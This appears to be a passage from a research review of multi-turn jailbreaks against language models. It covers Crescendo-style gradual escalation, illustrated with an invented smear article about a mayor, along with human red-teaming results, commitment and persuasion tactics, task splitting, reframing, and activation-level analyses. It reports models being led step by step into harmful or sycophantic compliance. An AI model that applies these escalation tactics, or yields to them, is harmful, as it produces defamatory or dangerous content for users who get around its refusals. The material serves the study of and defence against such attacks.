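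Applying the tight budget and the three-judge rule together changed the ranking of the methods. The method with the highest original score against GPT-4o fell from 92.5% to 44.7% and dropped to third, while the method originally in fourth place fell only from 74.2% to 67.3% and moved to first. A reader comparing the original scores would have been wrong about which kind of attack GPT-4o resists least.

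Comparisons between models can be more reliable than absolute rates. Huang and colleagues rescored the same replies to opening messages with judges from three companies. The rankings barely changed, but the rates did. GPT-5.4 was stricter than Claude Opus 4.6 on every model, by 2.1 to 12.8 points, and the gap was wider for some rules. For the rule on tactics that prolong a conversation, GPT-5.4 found a violation in 79.3% of the replies it checked and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49.3%.

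A judge model's reliability depends on what it rates. According to *The Great Pretender*, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judge models rating adversarial attacks did only slightly better than chance on average. Jamil and Schmitt got far better results with a detailed rubric and ordinary medical wording, and their judge agreed with the physicians' final labels on 94.3% of 1,200 replies. It still missed 51 of the 582 replies the physicians considered unsafe, so the published failure rates are probably a little too low.

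Even a good judge distorts results in long conversations, because its errors add up over turns as the model's do. Jamil and Schmitt's judge wrongly marked 10 of 618 acceptable replies (1.6%) as unsafe. If those errors were independent, a perfectly safe model would receive at least one false "unsafe" label in about 56% of 50-turn conversations. By comparison, a model that really failed on 1% of turns would fail at least once in 39.5% of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes the same problem in attacks that generate many candidate replies, where some of the apparent successes are judge errors.

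## How gradual escalation leads a model from refusal to compliance

A model can refuse to write something at turn 1 and then write it at turn 5, even if the user never repeats the original request. In gradual escalation, the model's own replies supply most of the content. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes this pattern and names it Crescendo. The user opens with a neutral message about the topic, then refers to the model's last answer in each follow-up and asks for slightly more, until the final request is only a short step from text the model has already produced.

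Suppose a user wants an article accusing Orla Denwick, the mayor of an invented town, of taking bribes, though there is no evidence that she did. The model declines the direct request. An escalating version might go like this:

| Step | What the user asks for | What a judge of that message alone would see |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral opening | How local newspapers cover bribery cases | A question about journalism |
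| Follow-up | Which points in that answer the mayor's critics might raise | A question about political debate |
| Small increase | A short opinion column built from those points | An ordinary writing task |
| Final request | The same column with fewer qualifications | An edit |

By the third reply, the model has written a column reporting that critics suspect the mayor of corruption. Cutting the phrases that attribute the suspicion to critics turns the column into an accusation. The final message mentions neither the mayor nor bribery, so the harmful meaning comes almost entirely from the earlier messages. A judge reading the fourth reply would probably notice the unsupported accusation, but judges might disagree about the third.

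Microsoft explains that each step of the escalation builds on the model's last response, "with just a small additional ask", which removes many of the usual signs of an attack. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

### The Crescendo experiments

Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft first tried the method by hand on seven models, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3. They used ten tasks, ranging from a profane rant to instructions for making an illegal drug, and made up to four attempts at each. The method succeeded on every task with every model, except for one task with Gemini Ultra. In two of the successful cases, the output triggered a separate filter in Google's Gemini service.

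When a model refused, the testers usually edited the message and sent it again, which removed the refusal from the conversation history. If the chat service didn't allow editing, they started over. The results therefore show what a patient user could obtain, but not how often a single uninterrupted conversation would succeed.

A second experiment tested whether the earlier steps mattered. The researchers tried to get Meta's Llama 2 70B to write something mild, a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The first message asked about profanity in general, the second about the word itself, and the third asked for a paragraph using "it". The researchers estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually opened a refusal.

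With all three messages in place, the estimated compliance rate for the last one was 99.9%. Without the first message, it fell to 17.3%. When the first two messages stayed the same but the third named the word, it fell below 1%. The request still had the same meaning, so the drop came from the wording of the final message. This fits the idea that the model had learned to recognize certain requests by their wording. But this was one short example on one model, and the first word of a reply only roughly predicts the rest.

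The researchers also added the model's previous answer to the history one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance generally rose as they added sentences, and it still reached 100% after they removed the most influential one. In this example, compliance therefore depended more on the accumulated text than on any single sentence. However, a sentence acknowledging that the word was controversial interrupted the rise.

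In a larger test of Crescendo, GPT-4 wrote the user's messages for 50 harmful tasks, with ten independent runs per task and at most ten rounds per run. On average, 56.2% of runs succeeded against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro, while the best of four rival methods reached 40.0% and 42.4%. Counting a task as broken if at least one of its ten runs succeeded raised Crescendo's rates to 98% and 100%, which shows how much repeated attempts can add. GPT-4 also judged the replies, including its own, and the researchers checked the highest-scoring ones by hand.

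Russinovich and Salem (2025) say in *Crescendo*, a plain-language summary, that they notified OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic three months before publication. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

### People against hardened models

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing for AI developers, hired experienced red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). The red-teamers tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviors listed in HarmBench from four versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, each hardened by a different published defense.

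Up to three red-teamers worked on each behavior, with 30 minutes each and no knowledge of the others' attempts. They used an ordinary chat interface and could take any number of turns. An attempt counted as successful only if human reviewers and then GPT-4o agreed that the model had produced the harmful content. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-message attacks and counted a behavior as elicited if any of the six succeeded.

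| Defense | Six automated attacks combined | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (reported by its developers) | 70.4% |

The defenses that looked strongest against single messages failed against human red-teamers more than half the time. Of the successful human attacks on HarmBench behaviors, 91.6% took more than one turn. CYGNET had the best record against automated attacks, but the red-teamers broke it more often than they broke RR.

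Li, Han and colleagues warn that the gap between the human and automated results does not directly measure the effect of extra turns. The human red-teamers were skilled, could adapt to each reply and could change the model's temperature, while the automated attacks had different limits and some required access to the model's internals. CYGNET's automated results also came from its developers' own setup. A cleaner test would have restricted the same red-teamers to one message.

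The study also covers tactics other than escalation. Red-teamers labeled each successful attack with its main tactic, and only one of the seven labels is for attacks that build up to the harmful request through messages that look innocent one by one. Others include hiding the content in symbols or synonyms and simply asking. The results are strong evidence that defenses tested on one message can fail in conversation, but weaker evidence about how much of that failure gradual escalation causes.

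### What later studies add

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review whose search ended in August 2026, found 45 multi-turn attack methods and compared escalation with persistence on the same harmful requests. Against GPT-4o, direct requests succeeded 12% of the time, repeated requests with minor rephrasing 18%, and escalation 71%. Three other models showed the same pattern, which suggests that the content of the earlier turns matters more than their number.

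*MultiBreak* (2026) found that the gap between single-message and multi-turn attacks widened as the number of turns grew. But it grouped requests by how many turns a successful attack had needed, so the groups with more turns probably contain requests that are harder to get through in one message. This grouping could account for part of the widening gap.

The numbers from these studies don't establish a trend over time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, does not compare published multi-turn success rates because the studies differ in the behaviors tested, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules.

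Liu, Li and colleagues tested 22 models on a fixed set of 2,345 conversations, each with three user messages. Their Japanese benchmark, *JMedEthicBench* (2026), is based on 67 ethical guidelines from the Japan Medical Association, on topics such as informed consent and end-of-life care. Language models wrote harmful questions that would violate each guideline, and the researchers kept those that at least two of five models refused. Other models then expanded these questions into conversations.

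Two judge models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the researchers averaged the two scores. Across all models, the median score was about 9.5 for the first reply, 6.5 for the second and 5.5 for the third. Three human annotators also rated 327 replies, and their combined score was within two points of the judges' average for 76.5% of them.

Much of that fall comes from the test's design, because the conversations typically open with something a model can answer safely and end with an explicitly harmful request. Some also use a fictional or academic setting, which is a different tactic from escalation. The differences between models are more informative, because every model received the same user messages. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 throughout and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9, while several models specialized for medicine fell below 4 by the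 third reply.

Specialization seems to have weakened the medical models' safeguards. II-Medical-8B, a medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, averaged 4.50, compared with 5.60 for the original. For the 32-billion-parameter pair, the scores were 4.85 and 6.40. All six medical models that Liu and colleagues tested in both languages did worse in English than in Japanese, so the Japanese language doesn't explain the weakness. They suggest that training on medical text may have overwritten some of the safety training. A hospital that chooses a specialized model for its medical knowledge could therefore get weaker safeguards than the general model's.

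### Task splitting and changes of framing

Two other tactics also spread an attack over several messages, and studies often count them together with escalation.

Splitting divides a harmful task into parts that are harmless separately. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it for a harmful aim $h$ and requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$:

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad\text{and}\quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i$$

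Here $\models$ means "is enough to accomplish". The requests together are enough to accomplish $h$, but no single one is. In the mayor example, a user might ask for a neutral biography, a general explanation of how bribery works and a list of phrases used in opinion columns, then write the smear article themselves. In escalation, the model eventually writes the harmful text.

In reframing, the user repeats a refused request but gives it a new setting or purpose. After the model declines to accuse Mayor Denwick, the user might say the article is for a novel or a class on propaganda. The amount of harmful content requested may stay the same, whereas an escalating user asks for more at each step. Reframing also differs from plain persistence, which leaves the request's apparent purpose unchanged.

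A check that reads only single messages misses gradual escalation because the user's last message depends on earlier text. Microsoft found that standard filters missed the Crescendo attack for this reason, and that giving existing, otherwise unchanged detectors the whole conversation "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo". It published no figure for the reduction. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) also concludes that a detector must consider the dialogue history.

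When an attacker splits a harmful request into harmless parts, a check on each message can classify every one correctly and still find nothing wrong. Checking the replies may not help either. A check on the whole conversation might reveal the aim if all the parts are in one chat, but Li, Wulianghai and colleagues point out that some attackers spread them over separate chats, so a defender would have to link those chats to detect it.

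Reframing gives the check more information, since the message may state the request in full. But a novelist or teacher could honestly send the same message. A check that covers only this message misses that the user asked for a real smear article a minute earlier, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block many legitimate requests.

### Whether the final answer is as harmful

The answer a model gives after gradual escalation may be less harmful than the one it would have given had it complied with a direct request. A column that grew out of a discussion of journalism may stay vague, and a historical account of a weapon may lack the details needed to build one. If so, the attack success rate can overstate the danger.

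Some evidence supports this objection. Li, Han and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when judging automated attacks, often accepted answers that covered only part of the harmful request. In JMedEthicBench, only scores of 1 or 2 count as a full jailbreak, so a third reply with the median score of 5.5 was at worst partly unsafe. Under Zhang and colleagues' stricter three-judge rule, most of one method's apparent successes no longer counted.

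But the objection can't explain the human red-teaming results. Partial answers did not count as successes, and when one red-teamer got only a partial answer, another started over from scratch. The success rates were still between 51.7% and 87.9%. The medical models' failures were not all partial either. In Japanese, between 64% and 86% of their conversations included at least one reply that scored 2 or lower.

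How harmful the final answer is also depends on when the tester stops, since one more message may turn a mild answer into a worse one. In one of Russinovich and colleagues' conversations, after the model had written an extremist text, a single follow-up got it to tailor the text to the residents of a particular city.

How much a vague or incomplete answer matters also depends on the kind of harm. A vague smear article can still damage someone's reputation, while technical instructions that lack a crucial step may be useless. To measure how answers obtained by escalation differ from answers to direct requests, researchers could remove a model's refusal training and have it answer the direct request. Raters would then compare that answer with one obtained from the original model by escalation, without knowing which is which.

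## Foot-in-the-door effects and the pull of a model's earlier answers

Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door technique, which comes from two experiments that the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966. In the second, a stranger asked California householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Those who had done a small favor for someone else about two weeks earlier, such as signing a petition, agreed far more often than the others. Dolinski notes in *People in a freezer* (2009) that the effect was strong even when the two requests had very little in common.

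Freedman and Fraser suggested that a person who agrees to a small request may come to see themselves as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". Agreeing to a larger request then fits this new self-image. Daryl Bem soon developed the idea into self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behavior.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. The effect weakens when experimenters pay people for the first favor, as the theory predicts, because payment gives them another reason for having agreed. But studies that looked for the change in self-image usually failed to find it, and Dolinski knew of only one clear success. He also doubted that such a change could last the average of 4.4 days between the two requests in these experiments. He had two groups of 12 students record every request they received. One group averaged 9 requests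 a day and granted 76% of them, and the other averaged 12 and granted 62%. If each answer changed a person's self-image, the experimenter's small favor would have little effect among dozens of others.

The foot-in-the-door effect has replicated unevenly. Hundreds of experiments have found some version of it, but its size in meta-analyses is well below that in the original 1966 study, which no later study has matched. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct repeat of the original procedure in two countries. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

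Refusing a request can also affect the next answer. In *To comply or not comply* (1975), callers first asked people to answer either 8 survey questions, which almost anyone would accept, or 50, which almost anyone would refuse. A different organization then asked them to answer 30. Agreement was 52% after the small request, 22% after the large one and 33% among people who had received no earlier request. The first two groups had only about 30 people each, so the gap between 52% and 33% could easily be due to chance.

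That result seems to contradict the door-in-the-face technique, in which refusing a large request makes people more likely to agree to a smaller one. But Jordan, who tested the technique on language models, points out that in people it depends on the same person making both requests. In a chat, the same user makes every request, so a model's earlier refusals could plausibly make it either more or less likely to comply with the next one.

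### The commitment experiments

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for his work on persuasion, lists seven principles that make people more likely to agree to a request. They include authority, scarcity and commitment, which is his term for the pull of an earlier agreement. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which Cialdini co-wrote, tested all seven on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The team used two requests that the model often refuses: to insult the user, and to explain how to make a regulated anesthetic. For each principle, they compared a prompt that used it with a control prompt that did not. They ran 1,000 conversations with each prompt for each request, 28,000 in all, and a judge model marked whether GPT-4o mini had complied.

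In the commitment condition, the model first received an easier request of the same kind. It called the user a "bozo" before the user asked it to say "jerk", or explained how to make a harmless substance before the user asked about the drug.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, repeated the test on three newer models that reason before they answer. This time the final request was for help making one of six regulated substances. They ran 126,000 conversations, 18,000 of which tested commitment.

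| Models | Final request | Compliance when asked directly | Compliance after an easier request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Insult the user | 18.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | Regulated anesthetic | 0.7% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash | Six regulated substances | 47% | 83% |

The jump from 0.7% to 100% is weaker evidence than it appears because GPT-4o mini's answers to the drug question changed enormously with small changes in wording. In the control version for a different principle, the user praised human beings in general and asked for a favor, then asked the same question, and the model complied 99.9% of the time. The experiment also tested very few requests. Jordan found that most of the variation in such effects lies between requests, so 1,000 repeats of one question are weak evidence about other questions. When Meincke and colleagues added three more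 insults and two more drugs, the average effect of the seven principles shrank, though commitment remained the most reliable.

In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, 22 of 49 comparisons were uninformative because the model either always or never complied. In the rest, the seven principles together raised compliance only from 23% to 33%.

The 2026 experiment is stronger. The researchers drew the substances from six pharmacological categories and kept only those that models sometimes refused and sometimes explained. This selection makes an effect easier to detect, but it also means the 47% and 83% don't apply to dangerous requests in general. The percentages count partial answers, such as a list of ingredients without quantities, as compliance.

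Reasoning did not remove the effect, although it sometimes exposed the tactic. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, quotes Meincke and Shapiro as saying that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, "compliance rates plummet". A commitment sequence gives a model less to detect than flattery or a fake deadline, because it consists of two ordinary questions.

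In the examples that Meincke and colleagues published for both experiments, the control for commitment is the direct request with no earlier turn. The commitment version adds a turn in which the model complies with a similar request, so the extra turn, the compliance and the similarity of the task could each contribute to any difference in the results.

Results for GPT-5 mini, which Jordan also tested, show why this difference matters. After the easier drug question, the share of its replies that were not refusals rose from 32.7% to 65.8%. When Jordan asked it for critical opinions about institutions, it complied 46.0% of the time when asked directly and 11.5% after answering a harmless factual question on the same topic. The requests and scoring differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but an earlier helpful answer can't be enough by itself to make a model more compliant. In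 the drug test, the earlier answer was a small example of what the user wanted next, whereas in Jordan's test it only shared a subject with the next request.

### Four possible causes

A model may be staying consistent with its own earlier answers. Chat software labels each message as coming from the user or the model, and assistants learn from dialogues in which the assistant usually behaves consistently. Anthropic makes a similar point about replay tests, where the model "tries to maintain consistency" with a conversation it reads as its own. If this is the cause, a reply labeled as the model's own should influence it more than the same text labeled as someone else's, and an earlier refusal should make it more likely to refuse again.

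Jordan favors a version of this explanation in which an earlier refusal covers only certain requests. Most refusals of the opinion questions amounted to a claim that the model had no good basis for a judgment. A later request for a single hedged opinion falls outside that refusal, so the model can agree without contradicting itself. A request for shorter instructions, however, is still covered by an earlier refusal to write instructions. This could explain why the technique didn't work on the refused benchmark requests in Jordan's study, most of which asked for usable material such as instructions or code.

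A second possibility is that the model continues the pattern in the transcript, regardless of who wrote the earlier replies. If every question so far has received a full answer, another full answer is a likely continuation. Jordan cites work by Anil and colleagues (2024) in which hundreds of example exchanges in the input made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and work by Wei and colleagues (2023) in which inserted examples of refusals made attacks less successful. If this is the cause, the effect should grow with the number of examples and persist when the examples come from another assistant. But if any answered question encouraged another answer, a harmless factual exchange should not have lowered compliance on all nine models, as Jordan found. The pattern would have to be narrower, such as one set of instructions following another.

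The model may instead be drawing a reasonable conclusion about the user. Let $B$ mean that the user's purpose is harmless and $U$ stand for the user's earlier messages. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(B \mid U)}{P(\text{not } B \mid U)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not } B)} \times \frac{P(U \mid B)}{P(U \mid \text{not } B)}$$

Suppose 90% of people who ask about a regulated drug have a harmless purpose, which makes the odds 9 to 1. If harmless users are three times as likely as malicious ones to begin with an ordinary chemistry question, that opening raises the odds to 27 to 1, and the chance that the user is malicious falls from 10% to about 3.6%. But if attackers begin with the same question just as often, the chance stays at 10%. An attacker can easily copy a harmless opening, so a model should not trust it much. By contrast, a user who asks to be called a "bozo" and then a "jerk" is obviously joking,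 and it is sensible for the model to comply.

If the user's messages alone cause the model to comply, changing its earlier reply should make little difference. In one example from the Crescendo study, however, compliance generally rose as Russinovich and colleagues restored more of the model's previous answer, so the answer's text had an effect of its own. But the final message in that attack referred back to earlier text, so the restored sentences may also have made the request clearer.

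The last candidate explanation is sycophancy under pressure, which predicts that compliance rises as a user keeps pushing or shows displeasure, even if the model has refused every time. It can't explain the commitment experiments, which contain no pushing, but it might contribute to the long decline in Salmani and Lewis's conversations. Salmani and Lewis suggest two further causes: repeating a request may make the harmful goal more prominent in the input, and a model's general training to be helpful may eventually outweigh its safety training.

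Several tests measure sycophancy over many turns. SYCON-Bench (Hong et al., 2025) records how many turns of pressure a model withstands before it changes its position and how often it then changes again. In Anthropic's test, one Claude model plays out a worrying scenario with the tested model over dozens of exchanges, and another model grades the transcript. The three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions.

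Anthropic also replayed older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic and had newer models continue them. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. So models that were rarely sycophantic in their own conversations usually did not change course in ones they inherited. This could reflect the pull of earlier replies, but Anthropic did not select conversations that clearly needed correcting. It attributes much of the result to a trade-off between warmth and pushback, since its training of Haiku 4.5 emphasized pushback more.

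### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers can compare the explanations by keeping the final request identical and changing only the history. Jordan did this for four histories, repeating each request ten times. The commitment experiments add one more history, but with different final requests.

| History before the final request | Tested by | Change from a direct request |
|---|---|---|
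| The model refused a more extreme version | Jordan | Up on four models, down on three, little change on two |
| The model refused an unrelated request | Jordan | Up on two models, down on five |
| The model granted an easier request of the same kind | Meincke and colleagues | Up, from 47% to 83% across three models |
| The model answered a factual question on the same topic | Jordan | Down on all nine models |
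| The model answered an unrelated harmless question | Neither | Unknown |

None of the four causes predicts all of these results. Refusing an unrelated request lowered compliance with the next request by at least 11.8 points in five models, as both consistency and pattern continuation would suggest. But it raised compliance by 16.8 points in Claude Opus 5 and 10.7 points in Opus 4.5, perhaps because the next request looked modest by comparison. All nine models complied more often, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, after refusing a more extreme version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated one. The effect of a refusal therefore depends on how the two requests are related.

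Jordan says the missing test is to ask an unrelated harmless question first. Without it, some of the drop in compliance after an unrelated refusal could come from the change of subject rather than from the refusal. The pattern explanation predicts that answering an unrelated question would raise compliance at least a little, especially if the two questions had the same form. The consistency explanation predicts hardly any change, because answering a question about gardening doesn't commit the model to answering one about drugs.

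The effect of several refusals in a row also needs a controlled test. Jordan cites Singhania and colleagues (2025), who found that attacks in several languages succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% of the time when the model's first response was a refusal. The requests a model refuses at once are probably the ones it would refuse later anyway, so the drop may be due more to the requests than to the refusals.

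Even a complete table could not fully separate the causes, because when the model grants an easier request, both the user's side of the history and the model's side change. Researchers would need to vary the two sides separately, for example by keeping the easier request but replacing the model's answer with a refusal. Compliance with the final request should stay high if the model is inferring that the user is harmless, since the user's messages are unchanged, but should fall if the model is following its own earlier words or a pattern in the text.

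Researchers could present the same exchange to the model as this user's earlier chat with a different assistant. The pull of the earlier answers should weaken if the model is staying consistent with what it said before, and remain if it is continuing a pattern.

Such an experiment would need many different requests rather than many repeats of a few, and a final request that makes sense without the history. Otherwise, removing an earlier answer would also remove information. The wording of the final request could matter more than any history. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of them on all four tries.

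### Whether a model can be committed to anything

Commitment is thought to influence people through their self-image, but nobody has shown that a language model has a self-image to protect. Meincke and colleagues write that models behave "as if" they were human, and call this behavior "parahuman". Without assuming an inner motive, they tentatively suggest that models learn the pattern from human writing, which is full of people who follow through on what they have agreed to, and that human raters then reward polite and cooperative replies.

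Human habits absorbed from training text don't seem to fully explain these effects, which differ from those in people. Meincke and colleagues found effects on GPT-4o mini about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments. In Jordan's tests, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when asked directly, but after refusing a more extreme request, one became more likely to comply and the other less likely. If both models had simply absorbed the same habit from similar text, their compliance should have shifted in the same direction. Differences in post-training probably account for some of the gap.

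There is also evidence that the similarity to people goes beyond the name. Meincke and colleagues cite Lehr and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-4o showed a pattern like cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done. As in people, the pattern depended on free choice. Self-perception theory would predict this, but a model could also have learned it from text about people who chose freely.

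Self-perception theory may describe a chat better than it describes daily life. Dolinski's title refers to his complaint that the theory treats people as though researchers kept them in a freezer between the two requests, with nobody else asking them for anything. A model in a chat is nearly in that position, because apart from any standing instructions, the history is its only evidence of how this assistant behaves. A single concession can be half of that evidence. The model could then infer from its earlier replies what kind of assistant is speaking and continue in that character, even without a self-image to defend.

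The payment studies suggest a way to test this. Researchers could have the model grant the easier request in two versions of a conversation, only one of which contains a standing instruction requiring it to do so. Like the payment, the instruction would give the model an outside reason for its first answer. If the model infers its character from what it has freely done, the instruction should weaken the pull of that answer on the next request. If the model only continues the pattern, the pull should be about the same in both versions.

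## What changes inside the model as a conversation grows

Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer for every token it reads or writes. Researchers can average the activations for two kinds of reply, such as refusals and compliant answers, or ordinary assistant replies and replies in some other character. The difference between the two averages is a direction, which they can look for in the activations of any new reply.

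*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* uses a method from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found a refusal direction in models' activations and showed that suppressing it made the models stop refusing. This is evidence that the direction helps cause refusal. A study that only reads activations during a conversation can show that a signal and a failure occur together, but not that one causes the other. Both kinds of study need access to a model's internals, so they use open models.

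### Signals of harm and refusal

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, examined five conversations in which Crescendo had succeeded against RR, the hardened Llama 3 8B that human red-teamers broke 51.7% of the time. They kept the final harmful reply word for word and varied how many of the earlier turns came before it. They then used probes, which are small classifiers, to label each token of that reply as belonging to harmful or harmless text, based on the model's activations. The probes were trained on 4,800 single-message exchanges, half of them harmful, and were at least 99.7% accurate on new ones.

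As the researchers restored more of the conversation, the probes generally labeled less of the same reply as harmful, both in RR and in the ordinary Llama 3 8B. The biggest drop usually came with the first restored turn. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single message contains enough harmful context to trigger a refusal, so the activations stay in a region the model associates with harmless text. RR's defense disrupts activations that resemble harmful ones, which would explain why it stops single-message attacks much better than multi-turn ones. Its developers reported that unseen single-message attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average, while automated Crescendo attacks, with up to ten turns and ten retries, succeeded 54.2% of the time.

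One of their tests bears on whether a model complies in order to stay consistent with its own earlier answers. They put the whole conversation into a single user message, which removed the labels marking which text was the model's. The probe results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. So in these cases the content of the earlier replies mattered, but their apparent author made almost no difference. When the researchers hid the earlier replies from the model as it processed the final one, the final reply looked more harmful in some conversations and hardly changed in others.

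All five conversations were successful attacks, so the study can't show whether the signal would have distinguished them from failed ones. The probes were trained only on single messages and may have picked up some other feature of long conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how the activations changed when they altered the history, but they didn't test whether altering the activations directly would restore the refusal.

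*State-Dependent Safety Failures* tracked the refusal direction itself, again in Llama 3 8B. At the model's last layer, the signal measured 2.35 for a direct request. In a conversation designed to avoid refusal, it measured 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and -0.008 after the third. About 94% of the fall came in the first turn, which gave the model an invented professional role. The researchers conclude that safety can fail abruptly, without gradual erosion. Part of the first drop may reflect milder wording, since the opening message was not the direct request. The procedure also kept refusals out of the history, so the later readings don't come from a natural conversation.

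The same study has better evidence on whether the history affects the answer. The researchers kept the final question fixed and edited what came before it. Compliance fell when they shuffled the earlier parts, shortened them or inserted a refusal. The refusal reduced compliance most when it came late in the conversation or replaced the opening. Keeping only the last two parts produced less compliance than keeping only the last one, so more history did not always increase compliance. These edits show that the history affects the answer, but not that it does so through the refusal direction.

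The researchers warn against raising an alarm based on a low refusal signal alone, because ordinary technical discussions and creative writing also have low refusal signals. That is plausible, since nothing in a chat about debugging calls for a refusal. They propose also checking for a growing link between the assigned role and the model's replies, but they report no false-alarm rate for either method.

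### Drift away from the assistant character

Lu and colleagues measured how closely a model keeps to its usual character as an assistant, a broader property than refusal. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer questions as 275 different characters, then subtracted the average activations for those answers from the average for ordinary replies. The resulting direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, has consultants and analysts near one end and hermits and ghosts near the other.

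They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns and ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Coding and writing help moved the models only slightly along the axis. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them much further from the assistant end, regardless of which of three models played the user. Requests for writing in a particular voice also had a strong effect.

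This drift need not build up from turn to turn. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. A model may therefore end up far from its usual character mainly because the user's messages have become more emotional, though each message also depends on the conversation before it. Drift can also reverse. In one conversation, the first message made Qwen play a broker of illegal financial information, and the model answered unethical requests. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its activations returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

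Lu and colleagues tested whether models give harmful replies more often when they are further from the assistant character. They created 2,750 opening turns with different characters and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between distance and the rate of harmful replies was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so distance accounts for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. The character also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

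Lu and colleagues also intervened on the activations themselves, with a method called activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

$h$ is the activation at one layer, $v$ is the Assistant Axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far $h$ extends along that axis, and $\tau$ is a threshold. If $\langle h, v\rangle$ is 3 and $\tau$ is 5, the formula adds 2 in the assistant direction. If $\langle h, v\rangle$ is already above 5, nothing changes. Despite its name, the method sets a minimum, which Lu and colleagues placed near the value of a typical assistant reply.

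Capping several layers at once in Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. This is the strongest evidence that the axis affects safety. But the researchers chose the best of many settings using these same measures, so the results probably overstate the benefit somewhat. The 60% also comes from prompts that assign the model a harmful character, not from long chats. The researchers also replayed the user messages from a few long conversations, and the capped models stopped encouraging delusions and isolation. Those cases are promising, but there are too few to estimate a rate, and nobody knows whether the method would work as well on leading commercial models.

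### A general loss of reliability

Safety may also decline because models get worse at many tasks when the information they need arrives in pieces. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries. Across more than 200,000 conversations, a simulated user gave each model either the full instruction at once or one piece per turn.

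Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early, fill gaps with wrong assumptions and then rely too heavily on their earlier attempts. In one task, a model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. A model that learns about the melting last may already have answered three hours, and must then give up that answer to reach the correct one, five hours.

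Performance fell by 39% on average when models received their instructions in pieces instead of all at once. The paper also gives average scores of 65% for instructions in pieces and 90% for full instructions, a relative fall of 28%, so the 39% presumably averages the losses differently. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse than with full instructions, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much larger. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models keep their ability but misread what the user wants, and the researchers' method for correcting this recovered much of the loss.

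The same weaknesses could easily affect safety, since a model that loses track of details may miss the earlier message that makes a request dangerous, and one that relies on its earlier attempts may build on a concession. This could explain some of the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured, especially since a model that begins with 100% safe replies can only get worse. But unreliability doesn't explain why one answered factual question made all nine of Jordan's models stricter. It also seems to be separate from persona drift, since coding performance fell in Laban and colleagues' tests, while coding chats barely moved Lu and colleagues' models away from the assistant character. No study has measured unreliability and persona drift in the same conversations.

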